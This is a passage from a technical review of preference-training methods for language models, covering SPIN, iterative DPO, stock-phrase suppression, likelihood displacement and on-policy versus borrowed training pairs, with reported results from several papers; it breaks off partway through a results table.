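where p_data is the answer's frequency in the data. (They write λ for β.) Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the old model gives the first one 80% of the time while the data contain it 20% of the time. With β at 2, one round brings the model to 50%. With β at 1, it lands exactly on 20%. With β at 0.5, it overshoots to 1.5%, and in the next round it would swing back to 80%. Chen and colleagues accordingly suggest raising β as the model approaches the data.

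The process can converge only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, which is also the goal of supervised fine-tuning. At that point, the model would repeat the dataset's errors as often as they occur in the dataset. If the model's answers had become better than the dataset's, further training would make them worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance.

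Two later studies, both led by Yibo Wang of Nanjing University, ran SPIN for five rounds and found that the model's average score peaked after the third. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral-7B, whose average on ten benchmarks rose from 48.42% before training to 49.33% after the third round, then fell to 48.57% after the fifth. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 40.26% after the third round to 34.70% after the fifth, below the 37.68% it scored before training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from a version of Mistral that had already been fine-tuned on conversations. The model's average rose from 38.56% to 41.14% after the third round, then slipped to 40.62% after the fifth. Ordinary imitation of the full dataset, with four times as many examples, reached 42.01%.

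Both papers attribute the decline to pairs whose two answers are identical. The loss on such a pair is constant, so every possible model minimises it equally well. But a constant loss has no gradient, so these pairs would leave the model unchanged and can't fully explain the decline. Pairs whose answers differ only in unimportant ways seem a more likely cause, because they still change the model, but not in a useful way. The set-up may also matter. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues combined each round's new answers with those from the previous round, whereas Wang's experiments used only the latest answers.

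The two papers offer different remedies. SPACE replaces the gap between the answers with a separate target for each, which trains the model to classify answers as real or self-generated. In SPIN's first round, the dataset's answers became less likely, though more slowly than the model's. Under SPACE, the dataset's answers became more likely, and the benchmark average rose in every round, to 52.43%. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds a third answer, written by the original model before any training, and trains the current model to prefer its predecessor's answer to that one. The predecessor's answer is therefore rejected in one comparison and preferred in another. The benchmark average reached 43.47% after five rounds.

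### Self-Contrast

Another remedy is to screen the model's answers before rejecting them. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, criticise SPIN for overlooking that some of the answers it marks as rejected are good. Their method samples 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. It then measures how similar each one is to the dataset's good answer, using a separate embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. In the main experiments, it discards the most similar 75% and draws the rejected answers from the rest. It pairs up to 16 of these with the same good answer for DPO training.

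The main result, also dated now, comes from testing Mistral-7B on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. On one dataset, the model scored 6.78 after imitation, 7.06 after one round of SPIN, 7.28 with one filtered answer per prompt and 7.41 with sixteen. It scored 7.22 after ordinary DPO on ranked answers from other models.

Liu and colleagues argue that extra rejected answers help because good answers to a question tend to be alike, while bad ones vary. Each additional bad answer therefore averages out some of the randomness in the update. Their analysis also implies that if bad answers account for three quarters of that randomness, and good and bad answers vary independently, one good answer with any number of bad ones reduces it no more than four ordinary pairs would. The measured gains did level off as the number of rejected answers grew.

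A stricter filter, which kept a smaller and more distant share of the answers, left fewer good ones among the rejected, as judged by a reward model, but past a certain point the trained model got worse. Very distant answers are often off topic, so the model learns little from avoiding them. The best rejected answers are plausible but wrong, and a filter based on similarity is poorly suited to finding them, because a wrong solution may differ from the right one by a single digit, while a correct solution by another method may look quite different. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose on one dataset from 41.2% after imitation to as much as 47.9%, but on the other it fell from 38.7% to between 37.3% and 38.2%.

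### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO replaces the fixed good answer with one the model wrote. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a grader scores them. The best becomes the preferred answer and the worst becomes the rejected one. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new answers for the next round. Chen and colleagues mention two early versions, one by Xu and colleagues (2023) that extended DPO to repeated rounds and one by Yuan and colleagues (2024) in which the model graded its own answers.

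Penalising rejected answers chosen by a grader pushes the model in a consistent direction, whereas penalising SPIN's rejected answers does not. In the four-token example, penalising every sample cancels out on average, but penalising only the samples that a grader marks wrong always lowers the probability of A, the wrong token. The dataset also no longer limits how good the model can become, though the grader's judgement may. The method needs answers of differing quality to the same problem. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, four samples include both a right and a wrong answer, and so yield a pair, about 75% of the time. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, that figure falls to about 4%.

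In three studies from 2025 and 2026, developers used preference pairs to target a model's characteristic faults. The fullest result comes from a model that writes one byte at a time. Over three rounds, the share of its answers with repetition or similar faults fell from 11.9% to 0.2%, but its reasoning got worse.

### Translations in the wrong language

Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, wanted a free model that could translate long English texts into Slovene. Their starting model, GaMS-9B-Instruct, often made obvious errors. It sometimes answered in the wrong language, and sometimes stopped partway through, perhaps because its earlier translation training had used only single sentences.

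Vajda and colleagues had GaMS and a second model, EuroLLM, translate about 67,000 Wikipedia articles and 30,000 news articles into Slovene. A language detector found the outputs that weren't in Slovene, and a length check found those less than half as long as the original. When only one model's translation failed these checks, it became the rejected answer. When both passed, the one with the lower score on COMET, an automatic quality metric, became the rejected answer if the scores differed by more than 0.05. For a fourth group of pairs, the researchers made the rejected answers themselves by adding an unwanted heading, such as "Slovene translation:", to clean translations. Of about 35,000 pairs, 55% came from COMET scores, 22% from wrong-language outputs, 20% from added headings and 3% from truncated outputs.

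| Model | Wrong language | Truncated | Average COMET score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaMS before DPO | 9.5% | 3.5% | 0.698 |
| GaMS after DPO | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.735 |
| EuroLLM | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.695 |

These error rates are for Wikipedia articles that the model had not seen in training. The fall in the total from 13% to 0.8% is convincing because a program can check both faults reliably. The gain in COMET is weaker evidence, since COMET was also used to choose more than half of the training pairs. On a public benchmark of single sentences, where such failures are rarer, the improvement was slight, with one similarity score rising from 0.8713 to 0.8726.

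The study can't show how much the model learned from its own mistakes. The rejected translations came from both models, in proportions the paper doesn't give, and the headings were artificial. Many of the preferred translations presumably came from EuroLLM, which made far fewer errors. Training the model only to imitate the preferred translations might have removed many of the same faults, but the study didn't test this.

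### Stock phrases

Some faults are only visible across many outputs. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, with human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text, and the words "heart hammered ribs" about 1,200 times as often. Naming one heroine Elara isn't a mistake, but doing it habitually makes the model's fiction monotonous.

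A program uses such counts to compile a list of banned words and phrases. The model then writes new stories with a sampler that, whenever a banned phrase appears, goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and draws again. Each correction also produces a training example in which the first token of the phrase is rejected and several plausible alternatives at the same position are preferred. For instance, after "Once upon a time, Princess", "Elara" is rejected and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" are preferred. The model generated both the rejected tokens and the contexts in which they appear, and no harmless token is penalized merely for being near a bad one.

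Paech and colleagues trained on these examples with DPO and with their own loss, final token preference optimization (FTPO). FTPO pushes the logits of the alternatives above that of the rejected token, but stops once an alternative leads by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the logits, lightly for the tokens in the example and heavily for the rest of the vocabulary. The table shows results for lists of 2,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Language models judged both kinds of writing quality, and diversity is the variety of vocabulary relative to the original model.

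| Training | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Diversity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

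DPO removed fewer of the banned phrases than FTPO and did much more damage, especially to long stories. Both methods used the same examples, so the difference comes from the loss. The weights in the earlier table suggest one reason. With DPO's β at 0.1, a pair's weight falls to half its starting value only when the preferred answer has gained about 11 in log-probability relative to the rejected one. Spread over an answer of several hundred tokens, that is a small change to each token. Here the whole gain falls on one token, whose odds against the alternative would have to change by a factor of about 60,000. FTPO's default margin is 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. Raising β to 1 reduced the damage from DPO but also weakened the suppression of banned phrases by about 16%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because FTPO also raises several alternatives at once and limits changes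 to the other logits.

FTPO also worked on Mistral-Small, where it removed 89% of the banned patterns with no loss of writing quality. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues could safely train only its final layer, which removed 66% of the patterns.

### Repetition in a byte-level model

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, into one that reads and writes single bytes. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so the new model makes many more choices per sentence and has more chances to fall into a loop. Repeated sequences appeared in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions. Instructions in the prompt did not help. The usual penalty on tokens that have already appeared did not help either, because every common byte appears within a few steps.

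They therefore switched off the program that normally interrupts loops, so that the fault would show, and sampled 61,600 answers, four to a prompt. They counted an answer as bad if it ran into the length limit, repeated itself heavily or repeated whole sentences. By this definition, stricter than simple repetition, 11.9% were bad. For each prompt with both bad and clean answers, they used the most repetitive bad answer as the rejected one and the clean answer that best followed a style guide as the preferred one. For logic problems, the preferred answer was the correct one with the shortest reasoning.

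The rejected answer was longer in 99% of pairs. Its median length was 4,918 bytes, compared with 634 for the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues divided each answer's log-probability by its length to stop long answers from dominating. They also added a small imitation term for the preferred answer.

DPO on 4,460 of these pairs cut the share of bad answers to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens. The growth is surprising because the rejected answer was the longer one in nearly all the pairs. The division by length may have contributed, since it gave each byte of a typical rejected answer about an eighth as much weight as each byte of a preferred one.

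Zhang and colleagues concluded that going straight to DPO harms precise reasoning. In their next attempt, they first fine-tuned the model on its own clean answers, including the shortest correct solutions, and then ran DPO on 7,004 pairs. GSM8K accuracy recovered to 92.7%, still five points below its original level. This initial fine-tuning resembles rejection sampling fine-tuning and makes clean answers more likely before DPO penalizes the rejected ones. The two attempts also differed in the number of pairs and training steps, and each was run only once, so the recovery may not be due to the fine-tuning alone.

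A third round brought the share of bad answers down to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of 252 answers that included reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. The median was 28 characters, compared with 136 and 210 in the first two rounds. Zhang and colleagues traced this to their rule for choosing pairs, which preferred the shortest correct answer and so systematically favoured answers with little reasoning. DPO trains on any consistent difference between the two answers in a pair, intended or not.

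They then changed the rule to require that the preferred answer's reasoning be at least a quarter as long as the rejected answer's and in the same language. The total lengths must also be as close as possible, so that the fault is the only consistent difference between the two answers. They also warn against training on too few pairs, because a run with 218 pairs made repetition worse. On one long Chinese task, training the model to imitate 200 clean examples did better and cut the rate of repetition from 20% to zero.

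## When the preferred and rejected answers are too alike

Closely matching the two answers in a pair, as was done for the byte-level model, also makes them more alike, which can worsen likelihood displacement. In likelihood displacement, the preferred answer becomes less likely even though the DPO loss falls. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the preferred answer to −110 and the rejected one to −130. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the preferred answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely. Answers outside the pair gain the probability that these two lose.

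Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Other researchers had already noticed it and attributed it to limited model capacity, training on many examples, answers with many tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in a setting with almost none of these complications. They showed a model a statement and asked for a single-token answer to whether it was something the model would say. After brief supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with other prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over the runs.

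| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
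| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other forms of "sure" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" without a capital or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred token.

The wrong answers did not always keep their gains. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by the fifth step, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. With enough training, the model came to favour forms of "no". But developers seldom train on the same pair 100 times, so the first few steps may better reflect ordinary training.

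### Why "Yes" can gain

A language model computes each logit from two lists of numbers, or vectors. The hidden vector h represents the prompt and the text so far, and every token v in the vocabulary has a vector W(v) of its own. The token's logit is W(v) · h, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. In the difference between two log-probabilities, the softmax sum cancels, which leaves

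log p(No) − log p(Never) = [W(No) − W(Never)] · h

Training increases this difference by moving h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). Any component the two token vectors share, such as one common to negative answers, cancels in the subtraction, so what remains may have little to do with saying no. The move also changes the logit of every other token v in proportion to W(v) · [W(No) − W(Never)].

In an invented example where each vector has only two entries, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives (−1, 2). Adding a quarter of this difference to h leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1.25 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" started at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end at about 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 59 times as likely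 as "Never", up from 17 times, but "No" has become less likely and the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled.

Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which works in the preferred token's favour. In the example, this raises log p(No) at the rate (1 − p(No) + p(Never)) × |h|², where |h| is the length of h. The push is weak when the model is already nearly sure of "No" and gives "Never" little probability. Taking both kinds of change into account, Razin and colleagues prove that the downward pressure on a preferred token w, trained against a rejected token l, grows with

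W(w) · W(l) + Σ p(v) W(v) · [W(w) − W(l)]

The first term measures how alike the two tokens are. The sum runs over all the other tokens and is large when likely ones point in the direction of the difference.

If h were fixed in a one-token pair, only the favourable push would remain, and the preferred token could never lose probability. Lowering the probability of an unlikely output mostly raises that of the model's most likely output, which is called the squeezing effect, but the positive half of the update would always outweigh this. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that the squeezing effect can't fully explain displacement.

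### The CHES score

Whole answers involve many hidden vectors, but a similar calculation applies. Let g(w) be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g(l) that of the rejected answer's. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g(w) − g(l), so it changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

g(w) · [g(w) − g(l)] = |g(w)|² − g(w) · g(l)

Let g(w) and g(l) be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer becomes less likely when g(w) · g(l) is greater than |g(w)|², because penalising the rejected answer then lowers the preferred answer's probability by more than rewarding the preferred answer raises it.

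The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is a cheaper measure that needs no gradients. Add up the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and call the sum H(w). Do the same for the rejected answer to get H(l). Then

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − |H(w)|²

A higher score means the two answers' hidden vectors are more alike and displacement should be worse. The score is −|H(w)|² if the two sums are at right angles and 0 if they are identical. If H(l) points the same way as H(w) but is twice as long, the score is +|H(w)|². Pairs with a long rejected answer therefore tend to score high, because the hidden vectors of different answers usually point in broadly similar directions. A length-normalised version of CHES corrects for this by using averages instead of sums.

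CHES simplifies the exact theoretical result, which multiplies each product of two hidden vectors by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets every coefficient to 1, on the grounds that more than two thirds of them are positive in practice. Razin and colleagues tested the score by ranking pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and taking 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. The preferred answers became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups, but their probability changed for the worse with each step up in score, and it fell in the higher-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so two answers can have very different wording and still cause it.

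### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. Both models already refused most such requests. Each model generated two answers to each of 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and the researchers used 85% of the requests for training. Another model classified each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a harmful answer, and when both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.

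For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. This is hard to avoid when sampling from a model that already behaves fairly well. A model that refuses 80% of the time will produce two refusals at least 64% of the time, and more often if it refuses some prompts more reliably than others. When both answers are refusals, the rejected one comes from the model but isn't really a mistake.

One pass of DPO over the training pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The pairs' only purpose was to teach refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall. Before training, Gemma twice refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but it complied afterwards.

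Choosing at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results, so how the reward model ranked refusals was not the cause. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers. The second result is harder to explain by displacement, because the harmful answers lost probability too, which one might expect to make refusals more common.

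The experiment used the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, and a smaller one might have done less damage. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO usually has this effect, and they note that many developers have used it successfully.

### Three remedies compared

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the damage. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which left about 18 pairs for each model. The second was to keep all the pairs and add to the loss an imitation term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. The third was to replace the models' own answers with human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models, with one refusal and one harmful answer in each pair.

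| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on other models' answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the imitation term |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did, even though it discarded 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. The lowest-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so a developer with a reliable judge could have found many of them from the labels alone. The score is more useful when answers are harder to categorize. The result also shows that a model's own answers can be good training material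 if the rejected one is a real mistake.

After filtering, the preferred answers still became much less likely, yet the models refused more often. Most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. Displacement is harmless when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one.

Displacement is more likely to turn out well when a prompt has many good answers. In mathematics, few answers are right, so almost any displacement does harm. Razin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier reports that DPO lowered mathematics scores. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, has a similar problem when right and wrong solutions share most of their text.

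### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

The problem is severe when two answers are identical except for one small error. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to call software tools with the right parameters. They made the rejected answers by prompting a model to put a specific error into a correct call, such as leaving out a required parameter. When they trained with DPO, the gradient shrank towards zero, and the correct calls became less likely along with the faulty ones.

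The tokens after the error help explain why. Suppose the next token is the same in both calls and has a probability of 0.9 after the correct token and 0.6 after the wrong one. By the rule for a single token, DPO pushes its logit up by 0.1 in the correct call and down by 0.4 in the faulty one. Because the two contexts are nearly identical, both pushes change mostly the same parameters, and the net effect is to make a correct token less likely.

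Cui and colleagues switched to Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that compares each answer with a reference point instead of with the other answer. The positive and negative pushes can then have different weights. They argue that the problem disappears as long as the positive weight is larger, but their formula doesn't support this in general. In the example above, the positive weight would have to be more than four times the negative one. KTO improved the tool calls of several open models, which is better evidence for the method than the argument. But the errors were produced deliberately, so the gains may not carry over to mistakes a model makes on its own.

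### Spillover between pairs

Displacement can also come from other pairs in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one DPO step on a single pair. The preferred answer and another answer with a similar meaning became more likely, and the rejected answer became less likely. When they took one step on a set of pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to spillover, in which an update for one answer also changes the probability of others with a similar meaning.

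The one-token experiments show that a single pair can be enough to cause displacement, at least over repeated steps. Razin and colleagues also find that more pairs can make displacement worse, most obviously when the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another. Stock refusals seem especially prone to this, since an answer like "I can't help with that" could easily be preferred for one unsafe request and rejected for the next.

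### Repairs that protect the preferred answer

Filtering can discard most of a dataset, so later work has tried to keep similar pairs and change how the model learns from them. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number f slightly below 1. The update then follows g(w) − f × g(l) instead of g(w) − g(l), where g(w) and g(l) are the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Compared with DPO, this changes the preferred answer's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × g(w) · g(l), which is an increase when the dot product g(w) · g(l) is positive. With a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, it was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs.

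Some of the pairs in that dataset are hardly comparisons. In one, the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female." DPO produces no update when the answers are identical, but DPO-Shift with f at 0.95 keeps 5% of the part that raises the preferred answer's probability, so the pair becomes a weak example for imitation. DPO-Shift also narrows the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1. Their DPO-Shift models scored higher than DPO-trained ones on MT-Bench, the conversation test.

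*ACPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that take both images and text. Under ordinary DPO, the preferred answers gained probability at first but lost it after about 1,000 steps. *ACPO*'s loss directs most of the change at the rejected answer, and the preferred answers kept their gains.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, stop using the DPO loss for pairs whose answers are too alike. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into one update. A change that makes both answers less likely fails the check, even if it widens the gap between them. They report gains over existing methods on several families of models, including in win rates adjusted for answer length. They say only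 that their measurements of individual pairs are consistent with less displacement.

Another repair changes the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimization moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions where the loss is flat, but nearly doubles the computation needed for training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) shift only the output layer before computing the gradient, which adds almost no computation. According to their analysis, negative updates drive the model's probabilities away fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and the method slows this movement.

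In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, both very small and old models, sharpness-aware training made the preferred answers more likely and slowed the fall in the rejected answers' probability. It also stopped the model's most confident answers from gaining probability. These measurements are stronger evidence than the theory, which holds the hidden vectors fixed. Under that assumption, a full DPO update on a single pair can't make the preferred answer less likely, as Razin and colleagues proved for one-token answers. Luo and colleagues nevertheless treat the squeezing effect as the same thing as likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer does become less likely.

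## Own mistakes compared with other models' mistakes and invented ones

The rejected answer in a preference pair can be a mistake by the model being trained, a mistake by another model, or an invented one. Public datasets contain many bad answers by other models, and a language model can produce more by inserting errors into good answers. A model's own mistakes take more work to collect, because someone has to sample and grade new answers whenever the model changes. The main theoretical argument for doing this work is that penalising an output the model hardly ever gives can make its actual errors more common.

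### The squeezing effect

In the earlier example of four possible next tokens, penalising the leading wrong token, A, moved the right token, B, into first place. Now suppose we penalise D instead, perhaps because it appeared in another model's wrong answer. The step size is again 1.

| Token | Before | After penalising A | Change in logit when D is penalised | After penalising D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
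| A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.32 | +0.50 | 0.58 |
| B (right) | 0.30 | 0.43 | +0.30 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.19 | +0.15 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

A gains 0.08 while D loses less than 0.04, so more than half of A's gain comes from B and C. B's logit rises, but A's rises more, and the right token becomes less likely.

For a small step, the softmax formula gives a simple test of which tokens gain. When training penalises y, another token v becomes more likely only if

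p(v) > Σ p(u)² − p(y)

The sum runs over all the tokens and is 0.365 here. Penalising D sets the threshold at 0.315, and only A's probability is above it. Penalising A sets the threshold below zero, so every other token becomes more likely. The sum is larger when a few tokens hold most of the probability, as they usually do in a trained language model. If one token has a probability of 0.9, the sum is at least 0.81, and penalising a rare token lowers the probability of every token except the most likely one.

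Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect and proved that, for a single choice, the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability. The effect is less clear-cut for a whole answer, because much of another model's wrong answer consists of words to which the trained model also assigns high probability, so only some of its tokens resemble D. The effect also depends on the loss. Unlikelihood training would scale the penalty on D by D's odds, about 0.05, and so avoid most of the effect.

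### Where the probability goes in off-policy DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs from public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of both answers, paraphrases of them written by ChatGPT, and various unrelated texts. All of these became less likely during DPO, the rejected answers fastest. Paraphrases of the rejected answers lost probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred answers.

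To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland went through each preferred answer and recorded the model's most likely next token at every position. Eight passes of DPO over the data raised the log-probability of these tokens from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers only from −130 to −90. DPO had made the model's most likely tokens even more likely, whether they were good or bad. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why long DPO training sometimes produces repetitive text.

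As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model before DPO to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers. This made the rejected answers likely, so that DPO could then reduce their probability. They compared the result with a model that had imitated only the preferred answers before the same DPO training, using ChatGPT and Claude 3 as judges.

| Passes of DPO | Wins for the remedy, judged by ChatGPT | Wins, judged by Claude 3 |
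|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The remedy in effect turns a mistake from another source into one the model would make itself. Its success fits the theory, but the model also saw twice as many answers in the fine-tuning stage, which alone may have helped.

### Fresh samples and penalties tested separately

Reinforcement learning usually combines fresh samples from the current model (on-policy data) with penalties on the bad ones. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the two by considering methods that use only one of them, such as imitating the best of several fresh samples, which involves no penalty, and DPO on stored pairs, which penalizes bad responses without drawing new ones.

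Their simplest test was a bandit problem, in which a program picks an answer and receives a reward. Each answer was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, scored by a known formula. They tried one formula whose best answers the starting model rarely gave and another whose best answers it already favoured. Smaller, more frequent batches of fresh samples sped up learning in both cases, but using older samples hurt much less when the model already favoured good answers. An imitation method improved substantially under both formulas when it also explicitly penalised bad answers.

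They then trained language models with artificial rewards for length. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, both fresh samples and penalties helped. When it favoured answers of average length, neither made much difference. In a third test, the reward again favoured short answers, but 95% of the training answers had been cut short, so they looked little like the model's own. Fresh samples helped even more in this test. DPO on freshly sampled pairs beat every other method in both tests with short answers.

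The full-scale experiments, which used models that are now very old, supported the same conclusion. Pythia-1.4B reached a higher reward when trained on more recent samples. Penalties helped even when the answers came from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mistral-7B improved more from DPO on these answers than from imitating the preferred ones.

One side result is less favourable to training on a model's own samples. When Pythia trained on pairs of its own answers, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely. When Mistral trained on pairs of answers from other models, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Mistral's greater capacity and partly to the pairs themselves, since answers from two different models tend to differ more than two answers from the same model.

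### Changing only the rejected answer

Fresh sampling usually changes the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones, so a gain may have nothing to do with whose mistakes the model trains on. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the preferred answer to each prompt fixed and varied only the rejected one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with reference answers, with a correction for length.

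| Training | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | 35.8% | 18.7% |
| DPO, stored rejected answers of varying quality | 33.6–36.5% | 19.2–20.9% |
| DPO, rejected answers sampled from the current model | 37.6% | 19.0% |

Using the model's own answers as the rejected examples gave slightly better results than using stored ones on one dataset and slightly worse results on the other. On both, the results were close to those of imitation. This is expected mathematically because, as in SPIN's first step, no grader had selected the rejected answers, so the penalties cancelled out on average. Fresh sampling meant that they continued to cancel out throughout training. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, this leaves little except imitation of the preferred answers and a weak pull back towards the reference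 model.

On-policy rejected answers helped more when they were selected by rejection sampling. With strong preferred answers, replacing 10% of the data with these rejected answers raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. With poor preferred answers, replacing 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The 10% mixture with strong preferred answers also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 58.6% to 56.7%.

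In these experiments, the quality of the preferred answer mattered more than that of the rejected one. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the preferred answers from low quality to the best available raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues similarly found that the preferred answers did most to move a small Pythia model towards its final answers during DPO.

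### Own pairs and borrowed pairs

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared borrowed pairs with the model's own pairs over two rounds of DPO. In the borrowed pairs, both answers came from other models and were taken from UltraFeedback. In the own pairs, both were sampled from the model as it was at the start of the round. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

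| Pairs in round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Borrowed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
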